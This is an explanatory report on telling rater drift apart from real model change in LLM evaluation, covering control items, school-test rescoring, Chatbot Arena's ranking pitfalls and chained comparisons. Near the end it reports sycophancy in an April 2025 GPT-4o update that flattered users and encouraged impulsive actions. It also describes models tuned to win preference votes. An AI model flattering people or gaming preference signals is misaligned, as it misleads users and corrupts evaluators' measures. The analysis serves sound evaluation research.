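Human ratings are the standard for checking judges, but the raters can change too. Zheng's reviewers seem to have stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary within a few years, and voters on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena may have become harder to please. To tell such changes from changes in the models, a developer can use a *frozen rater panel*, in which the same people follow the same instructions and procedure in every round. The raters' experience will still change, so the panel also needs *control items*, unchanged answers that it rates again in every round.

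### What a developer can hold constant

The developer can keep the written guide, the training examples, the rating scale, the screen layout and the number of answers that raters see at once the same in every round. Each generation should answer the same prompts, since harder prompts would make the newer model look worse. Pay should keep its real value, because it affects who accepts the work and how long they spend on it. The rule for ordering the answers should also stay the same. Shuffling the control items and new answers together in every round keeps fatigue from affecting the ratings of one group more than the other.

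A change in procedure can be enough to end a series of comparable scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils and tracks their results over the years. NCES, the government statistics agency that runs it, gives no figure for how consistent the scoring of the 2008 arts test was with earlier years, because the scoring procedures had changed. It also gives none for the 2011 writing test, because pupils took it on a computer for the first time.

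The developer can't control what raters see and learn between rounds. After another year of using chatbots, a rater has seen better answers, has been misled by some confident ones, and may recognise stock phrases that once seemed polished. Rating is also practice, so someone who has compared 2,000 pairs of answers probably notices things that an ordinary user doesn't.

### The same people or a new sample

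Keeping the same raters gives a more precise measure of change between rounds, because a rater's consistent strictness cancels when one round's ratings are subtracted from the other's. If a person's two ratings of an item have a correlation of ρ, a design that recruits new raters each round needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many per round to measure a change in the average equally well. At a correlation of 0.59, which is typical of the study of research ideas described below, that is about 2.4 times as many.

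But panels lose members over time. In that study, 41 faculty members answered the first survey and only 21 answered both. If most of the people who leave disliked the answers, the panel's average rises even though nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only the people who took part in both rounds avoids this error, but the result describes only those who stayed.

Drawing a new sample of raters each time by the same rule avoids practice effects and reflects what people currently want. But two samples can differ by chance in how harshly they rate. The pool can also change while the rule stays the same, for example if more of a recruitment site's members start using chatbots at work.

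Returning raters are better for testing whether models have moved relative to an earlier standard, while new raters are better for testing whether models suit today's users. A developer who needs to run both tests can replace half the panel each round. If returning and new members rate the control items about the same, practice probably hasn't had much effect.

### The correction formula

Suppose the panel rates one generation in round 1 and the next generation in round 2, along with the same control items both times. The correction is

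corrected change = (N₂ − N₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where N₁ and N₂ are the average ratings of the generation that is new in each round, and C₁ and C₂ are the average ratings of the control items.

In the first section's example, generation 3 scored 6.5, people then became 0.8 points harder to please, and generation 4 scored 6.3. Control items that averaged 6.0 in round 1 would average 5.2 in round 2. Subtracting the control items' change from the raw change gives −0.2 − (−0.8) = +0.6, the improvement by the round 1 standard.

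Subtracting the average shift in control ratings works only if the raters' standard has shifted equally for the control items and the new answers. If raters have come to dislike flattery and no control item contains any, the control ratings stay level and the correction misses the change. Like anchor items, control items should range from poor to excellent, and they should include traits that the developer suspects of drifting. If ratings of flattering control items fall by a point while ratings of plain ones stay level, the average would be misleading, and the developer should report the two shifts separately.

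Raters may also remember a control item, or like it better the second time. To check, the developer can give half of the control items to the people who rated them before and the other half to panel members who haven't seen them. The difference in ratings between the two halves estimates the effect of familiarity.

### How American school tests do it

Educational testing has long used control items, under the name *trend scoring*. When NAEP scorers marked the 2000 science test, they also re-marked answers from 1996. According to NCES, the scoring system shows current scorers a pool of answers from an earlier assessment, and staff compare the new marks with the old.

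NAEP relies more on a fixed procedure than on keeping the same scorers. In 2022, 231 scorers marked about 1.5 million written answers in reading. Scorers train on one question at a time, using pupils' real answers as examples, and for the more complex questions they must first qualify by marking a set of pre-scored answers well enough. Supervisors review about 5% of each scorer's work. Staff also record how they applied the scoring guide so that the next team can apply it the same way.

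When NCES has old answers re-marked in a later year, it compares the agreement between the old and new marks with the agreement between scorers in the earlier year, since two people marking the same answer in the same year will sometimes disagree. The two rates should be within 8 percentage points of each other for questions with two or three possible scores, and within 10 points for those with four to six. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* reports that in 2020, scorers re-marked 1,000 answers from 2012 for each of three reading questions for nine-year-olds, and gave exactly the same mark 77%, 93% and 83% of the time.

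Like weighted kappa, these percentages don't show whether the new scorers were stricter or more lenient. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that the obvious next step, a paired t-test on the average change, can find drift where there is none. This happens because testing organisations usually choose which answers to re-mark based on their original marks, for instance by taking equal numbers at each score.

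Because each mark is partly luck, answers given the top mark include some lucky ones, and their average falls on re-marking even if scorers are equally strict in both years. A re-marking pool with too many top answers therefore makes the new scorers look harsh, and one with too many bottom answers makes them look lenient. Analysts can correct for this by grouping answers by their first mark and comparing the new scorers' marks in each group with those a second scorer gave such answers in the original year. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, only this kind of analysis was effective.

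If a developer picks last year's best-rated chatbot answers as control items, those answers' ratings will tend to fall even if the raters' standard hasn't moved. Choosing control items at random within each type of question avoids this. If the developer wants a certain mix of good and bad answers, it can select them using one group's ratings and use a different group's ratings as the baseline.

NAEP's *Scoring Monitoring* explains that when scorers fall outside the accepted range, trainers and subject specialists look for the cause, such as poor training or particular scorers who need more guidance. Donoghue and Sgammato add that it may be necessary to treat a question as a different one in each of the two years, or to drop it. Retraining makes sense for raters who apply a written specification, because their job is to apply the same rule every year. Retraining raters who stand in for users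 would be a mistake, because it would remove the change in preference that the developer wants to detect.

These routines seem to keep drift small. A journal study summarised in Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, but the total effect on pupils' results was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company, so it has an interest in that conclusion. School scorers also have detailed guides, which raters who choose the chatbot answer they prefer usually lack.

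Liao et al., in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, found large errors when they linked two versions of a test through human-marked questions without re-marking the old answers. With re-marking, one scorer did about as well as two, so re-marking need not be expensive.

### A gain that the control items called into question

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, applied the correction to a system that proposes research ideas. In each of two rounds, 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven ideas for overall quality from 0 to 10 and on eight narrower scales, such as originality and clarity. A language model had written six of the ideas. The seventh, the control, came from a recent paper in the participant's field, and the team reformatted it to match the others. The second round came a median of 23 days later, and participants didn't know that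 one idea would return.

Between rounds, the team adjusted an automatic evaluator to match the first round of human ratings. The evaluator then chose six ideas for each person from the same pool of 100 as before. The average rating rose by 0.29 for the AI ideas and by 0.44 for the unchanged control ideas. Without the controls, the rise for the AI ideas would normally count as an improvement. Subtracting each person's change on the control ideas from their change on the AI ideas gave an average difference of −0.156, with a 95% interval from −0.766 to 0.454.

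Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain disappeared once they accounted for drift in human standards, but their study doesn't establish that standards drifted or that the system failed to improve. The rise in the control ratings has a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so it could be chance. The interval for the corrected gain includes both zero and the full raw rise of 0.29, so the raw rise is poor evidence that the system improved.

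Another 24 people rated the same seven ideas in both rounds. The team included them to test whether familiarity with the survey raises ratings, but a general shift in standards should have appeared in their ratings too. Those ratings rose by only 0.13, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51, which casts some doubt on the 0.44 but doesn't rule it out.

Most of the uncertainty probably comes from having only one control idea per person. The published interval implies that individual ratings of the control changed between rounds with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the changes in control and AI ratings varied independently from person to person, the control accounts for about 86% of the variance in the corrected gain. The corrected gain itself has a standard deviation of about 2.42 between people, so an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 0.29 would require

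n = 7.85 × 2.42² / 0.29² ≈ 550 people.

Zhang and colleagues decided against giving each person several control ideas, though it would be cheaper, because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes and they worried about fatigue.

With few control ratings, the correction can make an estimate worse. Under the same assumption of independence, it reduces the expected squared error only if the real shift in the raters' standard is larger than the control's standard error, which was 0.28 points here. A developer who expects small shifts therefore needs many control ratings before applying the correction.

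Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight participants gave each of the eight scales. If the standard did move, participants probably became more generous overall, which the formula can correct. But a few weeks may be too short for people's priorities to change.

### How repeatable a single judgment is

Much of the change between rounds is rater inconsistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people prefer chatbot answers that use stored facts about them, had ten participants repeat earlier comparisons after three days without seeing their previous choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", but that difference could be due to chance in such a small sample. The overall figure has a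 margin of error of about 10 points, even before accounting for the fact that only ten people took part.

A simple model shows what 68% would mean. Suppose a person leans towards one answer in every pair, and each choice follows that lean with probability p. Two choices then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. On this model, one choice in five goes against the person's own lean. That alone caps a judge's agreement with single choices at 80%.

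This inconsistency also makes differences between generations look smaller. If 60% of people lean towards the new generation and everyone votes with their leaning 80% of the time, the new generation's share of the votes is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. Distinguishing a share from an even split takes about 7.85 × 0.25 / d² independent votes, where d is the share's distance from 50%. That is about 196 votes at 60% and 545 at 56%, nearly three times as many. Recruiting more people is usually better than asking the same people again, because it also makes the panel more representative.

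Practice can create false drift. If experienced raters follow their leanings 90% of the time instead of 80%, the new generation's share rises from 56% to 58%, even though no one's leanings have changed. To catch this, the developer can repeat a few pairs within each round and check whether the panel has become more consistent.

Ratings on a scale are also noisy. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating of an idea has to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before one can be confident that the change is more than measurement error. A change in one rater's opinion is nearly impossible to detect from a single item, but a panel's average is much more stable. Detecting a shift of 0.44 points in that average takes about 200 repeat ratings at their study's noise level. Fifty people could provide these by re-rating four control items each, as long as each person's errors on different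 items are independent.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two very similar exchanges. In 136 of these (about 20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100.

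The average gap in these 44 cases is 35 points, but the team selected them for being inconsistent, so they don't show how often people contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of them as *non-attitudes*, meaning that the person had no real opinion and gave a number because the task required one. Some people may also have been careless, and a rating may depend on which other answers the person has just seen. Whatever the explanation, a greeting is a poor control item because its rating can change widely without any change in what people want.

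Removing inconsistent raters can change the standard a panel applies. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If a developer started filtering out inconsistent raters between two rounds, the panel could seem to have become much stricter. The developer therefore has to use the same filter in every round and recalculate the earlier results if the filter changes.

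### Seeing answers changes the criteria

Raters often work out what they want while they rate. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They studied practitioners building automatic checks for language model output, and found that people need criteria to grade the output, but grading it helps them decide on the criteria. Some criteria depended on the outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete guide in advance.

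Later work suggests several ways this could affect a panel. One PRISM rater scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at both 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest the answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on which consideration comes to mind. Zhang and colleagues think the AI ideas people saw during their study may have changed the baseline against which they judged the control. Within a survey, the quality of the ideas shown just before the control didn't predict its rating, but the study's design couldn't fully test for slower adaptation between rounds.

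A new model can change raters' standards simply because they see its answers. If generation 5 is the first to flag uncertain answers, raters may start to mark down generation 4 for not doing so. The fall in generation 4's ratings when it is re-rated then reflects a real change in what people want. The correction formula would remove that change from the comparison, so a developer should report the shift in the control ratings as a result in its own right.

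In school testing, NCES deals with part of this problem before the main scoring starts by running a pilot to find where pupils' answers differ from what it expected. A developer can do the same by having the panel rate a trial batch of answers from several model generations, then revising the guide and discarding those ratings before starting round 1. Placing control items early and late in each round shows whether the raters' criteria are still changing.

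No pilot can cover everything that later models will do. When new types of answer appear, NAEP staff add notes on how they applied the guide to them. If a developer has to add a rule in round 3, part of the panel can rate the control items under the old guide and the rest under the new one. The difference between the two groups' ratings shows the effect of the new rule.

### Eight model releases and two groups of raters

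In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave 726 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers to four models that accept images and text, and later gave the same prompts to each model's successor. Annotators rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written them. The measure below is the attack success rate, which is meant to reflect how often a model produced harmful content.

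| Family | Earlier model | Rate | Later model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| Pixtral | Pixtral 12B | 62% | Pixtral Large | 55% |
| Qwen | Qwen VL Plus | 39% | Qwen Omni | 34% |

Ford and colleagues held the prompts and the rating scale constant but not the panel, which had 17 annotators in the first phase and 12 in the second. The second phase produced 34,848 ratings, exactly 12 for each of the 2,904 new answers, so the second panel seems not to have rated any old answers as control items.

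The statistical analysis does allow for some annotators being stricter than others. It estimates that their severity varies with a standard deviation of 0.60 on the model's log-odds scale. The averages of two separate groups of 17 and 12 people would then differ by chance with a standard error of

0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12) ≈ 0.23.

This is nearly the same as the standard error of 0.23 to 0.24 that the paper reports for comparisons between GPT-4o and the later models. The standard error for comparisons between GPT-4o and the other earlier models is only 0.06 to 0.07. It therefore looks as if nobody rated in both phases, or as if the analysis treated anyone who did as a new person.

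The wider errors cover chance differences between the two panels, but not systematic ones, such as different training or a general change in what people consider harmful. Each model appears in only one phase, so the data can't show whether the later Claude model gave more harmful answers or the second panel was stricter.

A stricter second panel would have raised the paper's rates for all four families, but they rose for GPT and Claude and fell for Pixtral and Qwen. It is therefore fairly likely that GPT and Claude became more vulnerable relative to the other two, as long as strictness changed by a similar amount for all four. It is less certain that they became more vulnerable in absolute terms. The paper also reports that the later GPT and Claude models refused outright less often, which is some evidence of a real change because raters have less room to disagree about whether an answer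 is a refusal.

The paper's figures for the first phase are inconsistent. GPT-4o's rate on text-only prompts is 4% in the main text but 30% in the appendix. GPT-5's rate is 26%, which is much worse than GPT-4o's if the main text is correct and slightly better if the appendix is.

Control items would have added little work by comparison. If the 12 annotators in the second phase had also rated 300 of the earlier answers, mixed in at random with the new ones, they would have given 3,600 extra ratings, about a tenth of that phase's total. The researchers could then have compared those ratings with the first panel's to measure how differently the two panels rated the same answers.

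## Comparing generations in head-to-head votes

Ratings from two panels are hard to compare because one panel may be stricter than the other. Votes between two answers shown side by side largely avoid this problem, since a strict voter is strict about both answers. But each vote covers only two models, and in a long series, voters never compare most pairs of generations directly. Comparing those pairs means linking votes from different dates, which can give wrong results.

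### How a public arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known source of such votes is the website Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Arena rates models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together, because simple win rates would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The fit chooses the ratings that best predict who won. Arena reports them on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 55% win rate corresponds to a 35-point lead, and a 60% win rate to a 70-point lead.

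The fit can also compare models that were never paired in a vote. If A leads B by 35 points and B leads C by 35, A should lead C by 70. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this inference requires a path of comparisons between every two models and the same conditions along that path. If Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at chess and tennis, Tom would probably beat Ronald at chess, but these results don't show who would win at tennis.

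When two generations come from different periods, they are compared through models that took part in both. Without such models, adding 100 points to every newer model's rating would not change any predicted vote, so the gap between old and new would be arbitrary.

The linking models also have to stay the same. Suppose generation 1 beats a linking model 60% of the time in 2025. The linking model's provider then improves it by 50 points without changing its name, and generation 4 beats it 60% of the time in 2026. The fit gives generations 1 and 4 the same rating, although generation 4 is 50 points better. This can happen on public sites. Of the 129 models that appeared on Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, 23 had names that could refer to a changing model (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*).

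### Retired models, uneven sampling and changing prompts

By April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models that Singh and colleagues audited had almost stopped appearing in Arena's battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena disputes a number of their claims, but in its reply it promised to mark retired models explicitly.

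A retired model's old votes still count toward the ranking, but the model collects no votes on newer prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated the consequences with four models that were compared first mostly on one type of task and later mostly on another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type and only 20% on the second. When D was retired after the first phase, B and C ranked too high, and A and D too low, compared with a run in which all four stayed. In another simulation, with seven models, restricting which ones could be compared with each other caused four of them to be ranked incorrectly.

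These simulations show what can go wrong, but they don't establish that Arena's real network of comparisons has become disconnected. It probably hadn't as of August 2024. The 106 unchanged models in Chen and colleagues' data form 5,565 possible pairs, of which 2,231 met at least once. One model, gpt-4-0613, took part from June 2023 until the data ended.

Changing prompts are probably the bigger problem. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and maths, coding and longer conversations also became more common. A model retired in 2023 was therefore rated mostly on English prompts, while its successor was rated on a different mix. If the successor is better mainly in Russian, its lead depends on how many Russian speakers visited the site.

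Models also appear at very different rates. Singh and colleagues found that a single Google or OpenAI model could take part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Since July 2025, according to the *Leaderboard Changelog* of LMArena (as the site was then called), the fit has given less weight to kinds of battles that appear often. Arena claims in its current rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, that this keeps scores unbiased however it samples the models. But reweighting can only balance existing votes, and a retired model has none on this year's prompts.

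Selective publication can also inflate a new generation's score. Developers may test several unreleased versions anonymously and release the one that scores best. Part of that version's lead is luck. Meta had 27 private versions on Arena before it released Llama 4. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena points out that this difference is within the margin of error, but a developer would still gain by publishing only the higher score. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. Eleven points would raise the apparent win rate in an even match from 50% to 51.6%, nearly a third of the lead of a generation that wins 55% of votes against its predecessor. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest larger gains, but their size depends on how much the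 versions are assumed to differ.

Arena still allows private testing, but it now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. It has also kept a public list of retired models since June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. One accepted reason for retiring a model is that a newer one in the same series has arrived. That makes sense for a leaderboard, but it removes the older model that a test for drift needs.

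Arena's scoring rules also change. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since 12 May 2026 the ratings have included votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into battles. These votes involve longer and harder prompts, and they count only if they pick one of the two answers. They also favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena adds a term to the fit for each bias. It can estimate both terms from the votes because the same model appears on either side and after chats with various companies' models. Arena has also been adding converted votes from March to May 2026, which may shift existing scores. In July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

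Ratings published in 2025 and 2026 may come from different scoring methods, so it is safer to fit all generations together, using all the votes and one set of rules. Outsiders can do this only in part, because Arena publishes its ranking code but only a fraction of its votes.

### A million votes on models that did not change

Old models that stay on the site can show whether voters have changed. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models had fixed versions, either dated releases such as gpt-4-0314 or models with published weights. They estimated

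P("both are bad") = a_pair + b × months,

where each pair of models has its own starting level, a_pair, and b is the monthly change. Since every pair is compared only with itself, the arrival of better or worse models can't produce a trend.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

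The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one answer or the other, while ties stayed about as common. Among voters who picked an answer in 2024, the share who chose the stronger model changed by 0.00 points a month, with a margin of error of 1.9 points either way over the 7.4 months. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points before partly recovering, though few people voted in those months.

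One can think of each voter as rejecting both answers when even the better one falls below a threshold. Rejections could then rise because voters raised their thresholds or scrutinized answers more closely. They could also rise because prompts got harder, providers ran the models differently, or the website changed. Chen and colleagues tested these explanations by adding controls and repeating the analysis on subsets of the votes.

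| Votes and controls | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Controls for prompt language, topic and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy, one-turn English prompts | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Models with published weights | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Trend between any two changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
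| Same voter identifier over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter identifier and same pair of models | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

**Prompts.** The rise persists in each of the seven most common languages and on easy prompts. However, the recorded features of the prompts and conversations explain only 2% of the variation in votes, and the public data contain no prompt text. The closest thing to a test on identical prompts uses prompts that recur often and gives a similar rise of 1.61 points, but the standard error is 0.96, so the rise could be due to chance. Unrecorded changes in difficulty would have to affect votes much more than the recorded ones to explain the whole trend.

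A provider can change a model's system prompt or answer-length limit without changing the model itself. Chen and colleagues checked for such changes by tracking answer length, and only 8 of 40 models counted as stable. The rise is smaller among those 8, at 1.16 points a month. Such changes may therefore account for part of the overall trend, although the stable models also cover different dates, which could explain the smaller rise.

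The voting page's interface changed 56 times. The share of rejections moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points at the eleven major changes, the same as at dates without a major change. Traffic surged in the last week of the data, and leaving out that week lowers the trend to 1.56.

Votes from the same voter identifier became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting does not seem to explain the whole rise. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Meeting a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that their standards shifted slowly rather than in reaction to the model they had just seen.

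The identifier comes from the voter's network address. People in a household or office can share an address, and a person who changes networks gets a new one, so "the same voter" may be several people and a "first" vote may not be that person's first. This weakens the evidence about individuals, but the trend across all votes doesn't depend on the identifiers.

Voters probably did become harder to please, but the rate is less certain than the main estimate suggests. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better models raising expectations. However, the average quality of Arena's models rose at an almost constant rate, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. Not every group of raters becomes harsher. In Zhang and colleagues' study of research ideas, ratings of the unchanged control ideas went up slightly.

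The data end in August 2024. The rise can't continue at 1.71 points a month indefinitely, because a pair at 23% would reach 100% in less than four years. Anyone who extends the series into 2026 will have to leave out votes from converted chats, because they never include "both are bad" and would lower its share even if voters were as strict as before.

A developer who relied only on an absolute measure, such as the share of "both are bad" votes, would have missed a large improvement over fifteen months. The average model on the site in August 2024 would have beaten the average model of May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all battles was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

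### Removing the shared trend

Unchanged models can serve the same purpose as the control items that a paid panel rates in every round. Chen and colleagues used 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how much "both are bad" votes had risen each month across all pairs of unchanged models that did not include it, then subtracted that rise from the model's own figures.

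Before the correction, the share rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and 17 of the 18 models would have seemed to get significantly worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the correction works better for the average than for any particular model.

The small remaining trend shows that most of the change was common to all the models, but it isn't further evidence that voters caused it. A panel's control items are fixed answers, but these models answered new prompts every month. If prompts had become harder for every model, the correction would have removed that effect too. Having voters judge saved pairs of prompts and answers would hold the task constant and isolate the change in voters. Asking every voter which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable would also help.

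The stronger model's share of votes stayed flat, which is reassuring about rankings but doesn't establish that people's tastes stayed the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an average over many pairs can hide opposite changes. If voters came to prefer shorter answers, the stronger model would gain votes in pairs where its answer was the shorter one and lose votes where it was the longer one, and the average might not move. To detect such a change, a developer has to examine the pairs separately.

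### Chaining comparisons and checking the chain

Developers often compare each new generation only with its predecessor. Suppose five successive generations each win 55% of the votes against the one before, leaving ties aside. Odds of 55 to 45 are 1.222 to 1, and under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply along the chain:

1.222⁵ = 2.73, and 2.73 / (1 + 2.73) = 0.73.

The last generation should therefore beat the first about 73% of the time, a lead of 174 points. A *bridge comparison* can check this prediction by having the same raters compare distant generations directly within one period.

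Suppose the last generation wins 60% of the bridge votes against the first. Its lead is then only 70 points, about 40% of what the chain predicted. The developer should first check whether chance could explain the gap. Errors add up along a chain, so with equal numbers of votes per comparison, the chain's estimate has about five times the variance of the bridge's. With 1,000 votes per comparison, the 95% range is about 67% to 78% for the chain's prediction and 57% to 63% for the bridge's result, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though it would be plausible with only 200.

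If the gap is real, the next step is to repeat the five original comparisons with today's raters and prompts. Perhaps each successor now wins only 52% of the votes. Five such steps predict

(52/48)⁵ = 1.49, or 60%,

which matches the bridge. The raters or the prompts have then changed since the original votes, and some of the earlier gains are worth less by today's standard. Showing today's raters the original prompts and saved answers would separate the two, because only the raters would differ.

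If instead the repeated steps still give 55% each but the bridge gives 60%, preferences don't add up the way a single rating assumes. This can happen if each new model wins votes for something that matters only in comparisons between closely related models. For example, voters may notice a slightly friendlier tone when two answers are otherwise alike but ignore it when the answers differ in substance. A chart of ratings built from the steps would then exaggerate progress across the series.

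A bridge result below 50% would be the clearest warning, because it would mean that people today prefer the first generation even though every successor won its vote. Errors in the original steps can also lower the bridge result. If the developer released each generation because it happened to win its test, the published 55% results are probably a little too high, for the same reason that the best of several private versions scores too high on Arena.

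These comparisons require the first generation's answers, so developers should save a model's answers to a large set of prompts before it goes offline.

### Choosing a reference model

A design that needs fewer comparisons tests every generation against one *reference model*, an old model that stays unchanged. The choice of reference affects how well the results separate the generations. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 reference models on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark where an AI judge makes the comparisons. A poor reference greatly reduced agreement with human rankings, and the choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The best and worst models were poor references because they won or lost almost every comparison.

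A calculation shows how much this costs. Take two generations, the newer of which would win 55% of direct votes. Against a reference halfway between them, they win about 52.5% and 47.5%, a difference of 5 points. Against a reference so strong that it wins about 95% of the time, they win 5.5% and 4.5%, a difference of only 1 point. With independent votes and the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, the sample-size formula gives these totals:

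| Comparison | Votes needed in total |
|---|---|
| Direct, new against old | about 785 |
| Both against a reference halfway between them | about 3,100 |
| Both against a reference that wins 95% of the time | about 16,400 |

When only two generations matter, comparing them directly is the most efficient method. Don-Yehiya and colleagues find that benchmarks of the usual size are too small to reliably distinguish closely matched models.

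Even a well-chosen reference becomes less useful over a long series. If every generation beats the previous one 55% of the time, the fifteenth successor beats the original model 95% of the time, which makes the original a poor reference. Well before that, the developer should add a newer reference and compare several generations with both so that the results overlap. The developer should still keep the original for occasional bridge comparisons, because a replacement chosen from the middle of the series may already have drifted.

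### Winning by pleasing the voter

None of these checks can detect a series of models that wins votes for the wrong reason. As with Xu and colleagues' biased judge, voters who like flattery may prefer every successor that flatters a little more. The bridge will then agree with the chain, but this agreement shows only that the voters' preferences are consistent.

Developers have a reason to aim for such traits. In April 2025, LMArena said that a version of Llama 4 Maverick on its site was one Meta had customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version.

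Training on arena data can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on mixes containing 0%, 30% and 70% arena data. On Arena-Hard, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% with 70%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that an AI judge, not people, decided those wins. The model may also have become better at the kinds of requests people make, so the result alone doesn't show that it merely learned to please.

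A clearer case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that removed each change in turn.

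Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which tracks ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some of the testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, despite the testers' unease.

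The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

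In this case, two of the proxies for human intent conflicted. Users' immediate reactions favoured the update, while OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same immediate preference more precisely. A comparison with a much older GPT-4o might have favoured the update too. OpenAI needed a test in which the less agreeable answer was the right one, such as pairs of answers that people had judged after checking the advice. It could also have asked some A/B testers a week later whether the answers they preferred had helped them.

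OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions even when A/B results look good, and it planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. A sycophancy test should catch a repeat of this failure, but voters may next favor a trait that nobody has thought to test for. The only sign of a problem before launch was the vague unease of testers who knew the specification well and had spent time with the model.

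## Detecting when a reward model has gone stale

Head-to-head votes measure finished models, but a developer can catch some problems earlier by checking the reward model during training. The policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. A reward model is *stale* when it has become less accurate because the answers it scores, or the people whose preferences it predicts, have changed since the developer collected its training data. Judges trained on labelled verdicts can go stale in the same way.

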